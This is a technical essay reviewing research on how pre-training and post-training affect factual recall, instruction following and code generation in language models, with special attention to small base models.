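However, the comparison strongly favors the SYNTH models, because the 500 test subjects came from the same articles that the researchers had used to make SYNTH. The researchers also tested their largest model, which uses about a billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token, on 600 articles outside that set. It declined to answer for 67% of the subjects, compared with 20% on the original test, and its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined for only 7% and had a precision of 81%. The SYNTH models recall facts from a small, chosen part of Wikipedia well, while models trained on trillions of web tokens have spread their capacity over much more material. The number of training tokens doesn't show whether a model's coverage is narrow or broad.

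### Some recall failures begin in pre-training

Repeating a fact does not guarantee that a model can use it. An earlier paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* (2023) finds that a model may memorise a fact that appears in only one wording and still answer 0% of questions about it correctly, whatever instruction tuning follows. Varying the pre-training text, such as by adding paraphrases, reordered sentences and translations, solved the problem.

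The capacity experiments show that this problem is easy to overlook. Models that saw the same fixed biography of each person 1,000 times stored almost as many bits per parameter as models that saw a freshly worded one each time. But the models trained on fixed wording memorised it word for word, and a model can answer hardly any questions from text memorised that way. A hobbyist who makes many passes over a small corpus may have the same problem, because extra passes increase the training budget and the number of exposures but not the variety of wordings.

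Recall failures don't always come from missing post-training. A model that can complete a sentence from its training text but can't answer a question about the same fact has a recall failure by definition. If the cause is too little variety in the training text, SFT won't fix it.

### A test that distinguishes the two failures

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell encoding failures from recall failures using only a model's answers. The researchers collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two named things, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

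Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the article's opening, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a direct question about the bassist. The passages are typically about 100 words long and don't contain the answer. They resemble the training text that probably contained the fact, so the model has a good chance of recalling the fact if it stored it.

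Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to judge, and the grade for question q is

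g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

With three correct answers, one incorrect and four in the other categories, g(q) is 3/4. The model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows it if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. The criteria differ because one success is enough to show that the fact is stored, whereas reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

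Calderon and colleagues count a fact as an encoding failure if the model neither encodes nor knows it, and as a recall failure if the model encodes it but doesn't know it even with thinking (writing out its reasoning before it answers). They never allow thinking in the encoding questions, because a model could then work out an answer that it hadn't stored.

The table gives their results for the four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and for two of the leading models they tested. The token counts come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

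| Model | Training tokens | Encoded | Encoding failures | Recall failures | Known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 14.3% | 85.2% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 42.9% | 56.7% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 63.8% | 35.3% | 32.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 76.4% | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | – | 95.3% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.8% |
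| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 98.1% | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.4% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy. This holds for the frontier models of early 2026, in which recall failures far outnumbered encoding failures. In the smallest Gemma, however, encoding failures were more than six times as common as recall failures. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. In the three smaller Gemma models, popularity made more of a difference to whether facts were encoded at all.

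Encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% between the smallest and largest Gemma models, but this can't be attributed to size alone because the larger models also had more training. The number of parameters grows about 27-fold and the number of training tokens sevenfold. The 1B model is further disadvantaged because 302 million of its parameters are in its vocabulary table. Separating the two effects would require a 1B model trained on 14 trillion tokens or a 27B model trained on 2 trillion. Still, the 1B model encoded only one fact in seven despite training on 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times what the 20-to-1 rule prescribes.

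According to Calderon and colleagues, scaling in the Gemma family increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. Their figures can be read more favourably, since the 1B model directly recalled only about 6% of the facts it encoded, while the 27B model recalled 47%. Recall failures became more common overall because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

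Thinking helped the models trained for it, recovering 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they didn't encode. In Gemma, which was only prompted to reason step by step, thinking made the answers more varied and less consistent. A small base model is unlikely to gain much from thinking.

This test needs to be adapted for a small base model. The prompts tell the model to give only a short answer, so a base model would need solved examples instead. Even Gemma 3 1B gave no gradable answer to some groups of questions, which excluded about 10% of the facts from its results. A weak model may also fail to use a 100-word passage and so appear not to encode a fact that a shorter prompt would bring out. As with other failed attempts to elicit facts, the measured encoding failures are an upper limit on how many facts the model doesn't encode.

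A simpler check is to put the missing fact in the prompt. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026), in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, gave five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters notes written by GPT-5, which contained background knowledge, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. The notes raised the average score on a medical exam from 64.3% to 74.9%. Only the background knowledge corrected questions that a model had got wrong on every attempt. The procedures and warnings helped only when the model's answers had varied between attempts. If a model answers correctly once the prompt includes the fact, the form of the question wasn't the obstacle. The check can't distinguish an encoding failure from a recall failure, though, since the prompt may have helped the model retrieve a fact it had already stored.

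### When post-training makes recall worse

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found that post-training worsened factual recall, contrary to the assumption of developers who blame poor recall on missing post-training. While preparing for a competition in extracting facts from language models, they asked models for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5% of the true figure. For each place they sampled 8 to 12 answers to several wordings of the question, took the most frequent answer, and reported the score of the best wording.

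The base models completed sentences such as "The area of Lake Victoria is". The tuned versions completed the same kind of sentence and also answered in chat. The last column gives the share of places for which at least one sample contained the correct area.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Correct at least once, base → tuned in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
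| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The completion scores of the tuned models are the most informative. After tuning, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.59 in chat and 0.58 by completion. If the chat format had caused the loss, the completion score would have been 0.88, so the change must be in the weights. Khalil and Mourad call this loss the instruction tax.

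The loss from tuning depends heavily on the model. With 100 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.06 if we treat the samples as independent, so the losses of 0.29 and 0.35 are well beyond chance, while each loss of 0.08 could be noise. Khalil and Mourad also ran their complete system on all six kinds of fact in the competition, including national borders and places of death, and changed only the weights. In that test, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 points for both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B.

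Pre-training budget probably doesn't explain why the two 27B models behaved so differently. The older one was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), and the newer one on 14 trillion. Google DeepMind also changed its post-training between the two, combining imitation of a larger tuned model with reinforcement learning for mathematics, code, helpfulness and other goals. This change is the leading candidate, though the models differ in other ways, such as Gemma 3's ability to process images.

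Khalil and Mourad's samples can't establish their interpretation that the missing answers are facts the tuned model forgot. If the correct area has a probability of 5% in each sample, ten independent samples will miss it 60% of the time. Post-training may have made the answer rarer without erasing it. To reduce false statements, Google DeepMind, for example, added training examples that encourage hedging and refusals. Such training could make correct answers less likely as well as wrong ones.

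Several experiments could distinguish forgetting from suppression. One could draw thousands of samples from the tuned model instead of ten, or give it the passage in which the fact originally appeared, as Calderon and colleagues do. One could also briefly fine-tune it on the areas of other places. If the lost answers came back, the model must have retained those facts, because the new examples wouldn't contain them.

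The smallest model Khalil and Mourad tested has 12 billion parameters, so their results don't bear directly on a model with 300 million. They do show that a tuned model's score can understate what its base model learned. A developer who releases both versions should test factual recall in both.

### Fine-tuning on facts that the model doesn't have

Post-training can damage recall in one well-documented way. The answers in an SFT dataset usually come from people or stronger models, so they contain facts the base model never stored. Training on these answers pushes the model to state things it has no basis for.

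Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of solved examples and called a fact unknown if it never produced the right answer. Then they fine-tuned it on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Training did almost no harm if it stopped at the best moment, after 5 to 10 passes, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

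Longer training was another matter. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on a separate test was 37.5% at the early stop and 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all their runs, Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Practising known facts helps the model use what it already knows, and learning unknown facts hinders this by about as much. This agrees with the earlier finding about fine-tuning on poorly stored facts.

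The same thing happens in a much smaller model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand reached 93% within the first two passes, while it was learning the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

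The loss might come from a lack of room, from a newly learned habit of guessing, or from interference between new facts and similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching the model invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". Even a million facts about places with codes caused almost no forgetting, but facts about places with realistic names caused a lot, and the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Lack of room or a habit of guessing should have caused forgetting in both cases, so interference is the best explanation.

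The damage is also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass, then penalised it during further training for moving away from the predictions it made at that point. It still learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Ordinary SFT on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where facts are incidental, lowered factual accuracy from 82.0% to 79.5%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 85.2% instead. Post-training on general instructions can therefore improve factual recall somewhat, if the training method protects the facts the model has already learned.

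A different remedy is to remove unknown facts from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 conversations in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each answer into claims, had another model write five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two answers per question from the base model. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. By this criterion, 79.4% of the factual claims were known. Another model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims.

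In their most careful experiment, they varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. The number of training examples with a refusal was the same each time. Afterwards they asked the models for biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
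| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the answers more reliable but also produced fewer true statements, because the model declined to write 214 of the biographies. It had become better at declining when it knew little, but had not gained any knowledge. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more conservative response policy. A score that counts only the accuracy of the answers given would make this look like better recall.

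The harm from an SFT dataset should therefore depend on the model as well as the data. Qwen3-4B-Base had already stored roughly four fifths of the factual claims in those conversations. A base model with 300 million parameters and a few billion training tokens would probably have stored far fewer, so the same conversations would mostly train it to state things it had never stored. Its answers might then be better in form and more confident, but wrong at least as often. The smallest model in these three studies has 1.5 billion parameters, and the size of the effect in smaller models is still unknown.

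## Instruction following: what post-training adds to a base model

Developers use SFT mainly to get a model that carries out a request and then stops, and few use it to teach facts. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how base models usually fail to carry out requests: they repeat the question, make up more questions, add background to the question, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Post-training can clearly correct these failures. Since 2023 researchers have debated whether it does much else, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fine-tune a weak base model.

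### How SFT changes what the model does

In SFT, the training program uses the chat template to join a prompt and its response into one sequence of tokens, with a marker before each turn and a special token at the end. The loss is the one from pre-training, but it usually covers only the response. For a prompt x and a response with the tokens r₁ to rₙ,

loss = −[log p(r₁ | x) + log p(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

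Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris." A base model might give "The" a probability of only 5%, because another quiz question is more likely to follow. The loss at "The" is then 3.0. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.22. A training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 for "The" and 0.2 for "Paris". With these invented but plausible numbers, training mostly teaches the model to start answering and changes its knowledge of the capital very little. If the model had never stored the fact, the loss at "Paris" would be high too, and SFT would be teaching it something new, with the risks described above.

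The template matters because its markers recur in every example, so the model learns that an answer follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, whatever that marker looks like. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers with the letters A and B and reached the same conclusions. A tuned model can therefore fail badly when someone runs it with a different template, as nkthebass warned about TinyBrainBot.

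The model learns to stop in the same way. The token that ends the turn is part of the response, so it counts towards the loss, and the model learns to predict it when an answer is complete. Developers can easily set this token incorrectly. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training program, warns that some base models come with a template whose end token differs from the one the program expects, and that responses end correctly only if the two match. If a small model never stops generating text, the cause may be a configuration error rather than a lack of ability.

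By convention, developers leave the prompt out of the SFT loss, but not all do. Hugging Face's program leaves it out by default if the dataset stores prompts and responses separately, but developers have to choose that setting for a dataset of whole conversations. Two developers who both report SFT may therefore have used different losses.

The convention of computing the loss only on the response is not necessarily the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, using 35 combinations of weights for the prompt and response losses. The conventional combination, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, never had the highest average over five benchmarks. The best combination beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest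 model, the gain ranged from 0.45% to 14.81%, depending on the dataset. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the best of the 35 combinations using the same scores they reported.

SFT gives the model responses to imitate. Preference training, which usually comes after SFT, also shows it what to avoid. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It is simpler than OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT because it needs no second model to score responses. Both methods suit qualities such as helpfulness and politeness, for which there is no single correct response to copy.

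### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If SFT mostly teaches a model to start answering, a few examples might be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this hypothesis on the base model LLaMA, in its version with 65 billion parameters. The researchers selected 750 questions and answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and added 250 other examples, most of which they wrote themselves. These 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens. After SFT on them alone, people compared the responses of the resulting model, LIMA, to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response as equal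 or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, the ratings of its responses stayed flat. More varied prompts and better responses in the training data did raise the ratings. A model fine-tuned without any dialogues failed in 15 of 42 conversation turns, but with 30 dialogues added to the training set it failed in only 1 of 46. It seems unlikely that 30 dialogues could teach a model to converse if it hadn't already learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

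Lin and colleagues measured how post-training changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how its base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the opening words of refusals. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

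These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far, so it was continuing an answer that had already started well. A few tokens can also determine whether an answer is good. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding the other 5% of moves may be very hard.

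The prompting experiment of Lin and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the base model has to write the whole answer itself. Their method, URIAL, leaves the parameters alone and puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers before the user's request, 1,011 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety:

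| Base model | Simple template only | URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat post-training on the two stronger base models but not on Llama 2 7B, the weakest. This suggests that a good prompt is a poorer substitute for post-training when the base model is weak, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Style also had a large effect on the ratings, as Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 when a few plainly written examples replaced URIAL's. Lin and colleagues also found that open models were weaker than OpenAI's in mathematics and code, with or without URIAL.

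Hewitt and colleagues went further and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the responses in the LIMA set, each with an empty prompt, so the training couldn't teach the model which response belongs to which request. They then used a language model to judge its answers against those of a copy trained with ordinary SFT on the same set. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against ordinary SFT |
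|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning on responses without instructions | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics problems only | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning on poems only | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning on short Python programs only | 16.9% |
| Fine-tuning on chess games only | 2.1% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |

The model trained on poems could write ordinary prose about how US states got their names. Only the chess model kept to its training format, producing almost nothing but chess games.

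The three rules changed the base model's probabilities directly. For each possible next token w after the text x, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied two probabilities and rescaled the results so that they added up to 1:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

The first rule makes the end token gradually more likely as the response grows. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example to make the model less likely to repeat the template's markers or begin a needless refusal with "I". The third penalises tokens that the response already contains. Removing the first rule cut the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others. Much of the win rate therefore came from ending responses in time. Even with all three rules, the responses lost about three quarters of the comparisons.

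Hewitt and colleagues suggest that such crude changes work because the base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, but assigns all such responses a lower probability than other kinds of text, such as more questions. They tested this by giving models an instruction and comparing the probability of the matching response with that of a response to another, randomly chosen instruction. The matching response was more probable 80.4% of the time in the Llama-2-7B base model and 77.4% of the time after SFT. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. OLMo's developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pre-training, so the ability probably came from ordinary text, although web text also contains many questions with answers.

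These results are good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter base model needs little help to start behaving like an assistant. They are weaker evidence of what the model can do after that, because almost all of them depend on which response a person or a language model preferred.

### Reasoning keeps improving after the style has settled

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with correct answers instead. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples for mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

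P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 1.6. The scores therefore didn't level off after a thousand examples, as a simple reading of the hypothesis would predict. Instruction following improved less regularly than mathematics or code.

They also used GPT-4o to label the wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on the multi-step questions. The labels covered errors in format, reasoning and, for mathematics, arithmetic. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. A developer who checked only the format of the answers might have stopped after 100 examples, when the model was still getting many problems wrong.

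To compare general chat data with task data, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA set, and separate copies on 1,000 examples for each task:

| Test | Accuracy after general chat data | Accuracy after task data | Judge preferred the chat version | Judge preferred the task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

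In mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, nearly always preferred the model that was wrong more often, though on the multi-step questions it preferred the more accurate one. The judge was given the same prompt used to evaluate LIMA, so the mathematics result casts doubt on the preference results that supported the hypothesis. A developer can't tell whether preference ratings track accuracy without also checking the answers.

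The gap of almost 32 points in mathematics could mean that the task examples taught the model mathematics, or that they showed it how to use what it already knew by breaking a problem into smaller questions. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Either way, their results show that 1,000 good examples of chat are not enough to bring out everything a base model can do.

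They also tested whether post-training changes how well a model uses a fact given in its prompt. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and put the relevant event in the prompt. Some questions needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. The base model answered 34% of these correctly, and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71%. Some of the gain again came from learning to answer, since the base model reached 51% after fine-tuning on simple questions about the events. The remaining 20 points are harder to explain as a change in answering style.

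The three smaller Llama models and two others that Chatterjee and colleagues trained also had lower average scores after SFT on LIMA's 1,000 examples than after SFT on either of two much larger sets. With the usual loss, Llama-3.2-1B scored 24.6 with LIMA, 28.3 with about 52,000 examples and 28.6 with 150,000. However, the models may have scored lower with LIMA because they had too little training, since five passes over LIMA took only about 80 training steps, compared with more than 1,600 for the 52,000-example set.

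### An attempt to separate style from deeper knowledge

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the effect of post-training is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. They kept everything before the last layer as it was in the base model and trained only a correction to W:

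scores = (W + ΔW) · h

The correction had to make the base model's predictions match those of the post-trained model as closely as possible. Chen and colleagues reason that a change to W can make some words more likely than others but can't change how the model combines information from the text. They therefore call whatever ΔW can reproduce superficial, and the rest deeper.

For Llama 2, the correction removed unsafe and toxic responses on their tests as completely as the full post-training did. In mathematics it recovered only part of the gain:

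| Model | Base | Base with corrected last layer | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, grade-school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, grade-school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

One of the mathematics problems was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastries. The base model ignored the quantities and added up the prices per dozen. With the corrected last layer, it set out the problem properly and found the three subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The post-trained model gave the correct sum, $694. For the first digit of the sum, the base model's first choice was 8 and the post-trained model's was 6. A count like that of Lin and colleagues would record this as one changed token among dozens, although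 it determined whether the answer was correct.

The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million parameters, so replacing them all is a substantial change. A change to one earlier layer might be tiny and still count as deep. Chen and colleagues show that choosing different words doesn't account for the whole effect of post-training, but not that the model learned the rest from scratch.

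### How much information does a base model need?

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis showed that a little post-training improves a base model a lot, and critics showed that further post-training keeps improving it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that these findings are compatible and that the hypothesis was too vague to test. It doesn't define "knowledge" or specify how good a model has to be for its post-training to count as finished.

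They propose a measure called task complexity. Let T be a task with a scoring method, δ a target score and θ the parameters of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use those parameters:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a pre-trained model. How short the program must be and how well it must score remain open, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report a curve of scores against program lengths instead of judging the hypothesis true or false.

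Each program is a Python script together with whatever the model needs for the task, and common software libraries don't count toward its size. One kind of program contains a prompt, another contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, and a third contains parameters to add to the model. The researchers compress prompts and examples using the model's predictions, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the average were 3 bits per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take a little over 2 million bits, or about 280 kilobytes.

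This puts the earlier experiments on one scale. Prompts like URIAL's gave the best results for the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of examples for medium lengths, and added parameters for the longest. On the mathematics test, Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes). Without such help, none of the three pre-trained models in the study had scored above 29.6%. Olmo reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs barely improved on that. So a very short program was enough to bring out a large part of the ability, but the last few points took hundreds of times as much information.

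For instruction following they used IFEval, which checks responses automatically against rules such as "do not use commas". They compared Olmo 3 7B with a copy whose parameters were still random, and so had a pre-training budget of zero:

| Starting point | Best IFEval score reached | Best mathematics score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| Pre-trained Olmo 3 7B | 68.5% | 67.6% |

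The same kinds of adaptation that brought the pre-trained model to 68.5% achieved little when they started from random parameters. Pre-training was therefore essential, which supports half of the hypothesis.

The best score is less favourable to it, because the pre-trained model needed a program of about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach 68.5%. That is tiny compared with the model's pre-training data, but around ten times my rough estimate of the size of LIMA's whole dataset.

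For post-trained models, increasing program length beyond about 10⁴ bits, just over a kilobyte, made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes a high score possible and that post-training makes it reachable with a short program.

Post-training also seems to have raised the highest scores a model can reach. The best IFEval score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 49.6% before post-training to 70.5% after it, and its best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. If post-training only brought out existing abilities, a thorough enough search should have found programs that got the pre-trained model to the same scores.

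The program lengths are only upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist, and some are probably very loose. For example, SmolLM3 reached its best pre-trained mathematics score only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, which contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The fine-tuning examples came to only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that contained them and repeated the training should, in principle, produce the same copy at less than a thousandth of the length.

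The comparison between pre-trained and post-trained models also favours the post-trained ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had included training data for the mathematics problems and for the kind of rule IFEval tests. A model already trained for a test needs little further information to do well on it. The pre-trained checkpoints also seem to come from the end of the first stage of pre-training. SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training, which may account for some of its 21-point gain on IFEval.

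### What light post-training should repair in a small model

Most models in this dispute had at least 3 billion parameters, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, had about 1 billion. SmolLM3 had seen 8 trillion tokens by the end of its first stage of pre-training. A model with 300 million parameters and a few billion tokens may lack the connection between a request and a suitable response that all the light methods rely on. The ranking test of Hewitt and colleagues can check for this connection without any training. On 500 pairs of instructions, guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about 2 points. A result close to 50% would suggest that the model needs more pre-training or more parameters before training on a few thousand examples can help much.

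A high result would be less conclusive, because a model could pass by matching words. A model needs little understanding to match a tiramisu recipe to a request that mentions tiramisu. A stricter test would compare two responses on the same subject, such as a summary of an article and a list of objections to it, when the instruction asks for only one.

If a small model passes, light SFT should fix the failures that come from continuing a document instead of answering a request. The model should stop adding quiz questions, end its answer at a sensible point and use a simple format, such as a list, when asked. A thousand examples may not be quite enough, since Zhou and colleagues found training more stable with at least 2,000 even for a 7-billion-parameter model. TinyBrainBot's 33,000 examples were evidently enough for simple instructions.

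Light SFT is unlikely to supply missing facts, reliable arithmetic or competence in a programming language that barely appeared in the model's training data. Larger amounts of task data can improve some of these, as they did for mathematics in Llama 3 8B, but that changes more than how the model responds.

The effect of post-training is hardest to predict for requests with several conditions. A model asked for three sentences without commas that mention a certain word twice has to know the format and keep track of the conditions while it writes. A developer could fine-tune copies of the model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and count formatting errors separately from missed conditions. If the formatting errors level off and the model still misses as many conditions as before, more chat examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

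## Code generation: too little code in the data or the wrong form of answer

Most coding benchmarks give a model a short task, run the program it writes and record only whether the program passes a set of tests. HumanEval, the best known, has 164 Python problems. Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Since the prompt is the beginning of a Python file, a base model can attempt it without post-training. It can fail for several reasons, not all of them related to programming.

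### Where a coding task can go wrong

| Stage | What a failure looks like | What the stage mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | More task descriptions, or prose about the task | Post-training if the request is a chat message, much less if the prompt is already code |
| Knowing the syntax and libraries | Code that doesn't compile, or calls to functions that don't exist | Code in the pre-training data |
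| Composing a correct program | Code that runs and gives the wrong result | Code in the pre-training data, model size, and post-training on programming tasks |
| Stopping | A correct function followed by text that breaks the file | Post-training, or a harness that cuts the output at the right place |
| Extracting the program | A correct program that the harness cuts or joins wrongly | The harness, meaning the software that runs the benchmark |

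Error messages help locate the failure. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) sorts failed programs into four kinds: those that don't parse or compile, those that crash, those that run out of time, and those that run but print the wrong result. The study asked 15 models with 7 to 34 billion parameters to write well-known algorithms in seven programming languages, and 41.2% of the programs passed. In Python and JavaScript, the most common failure was a wrong result, which belongs to the third stage. In compiled languages, a larger share of programs failed before they could run.

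If most of a small model's programs fail to parse, the problem is more basic, but the same error message can result from poor knowledge of the syntax, a failure to stop generating, or faulty extraction of the program from the output. A developer has to read the raw output to tell these causes apart.

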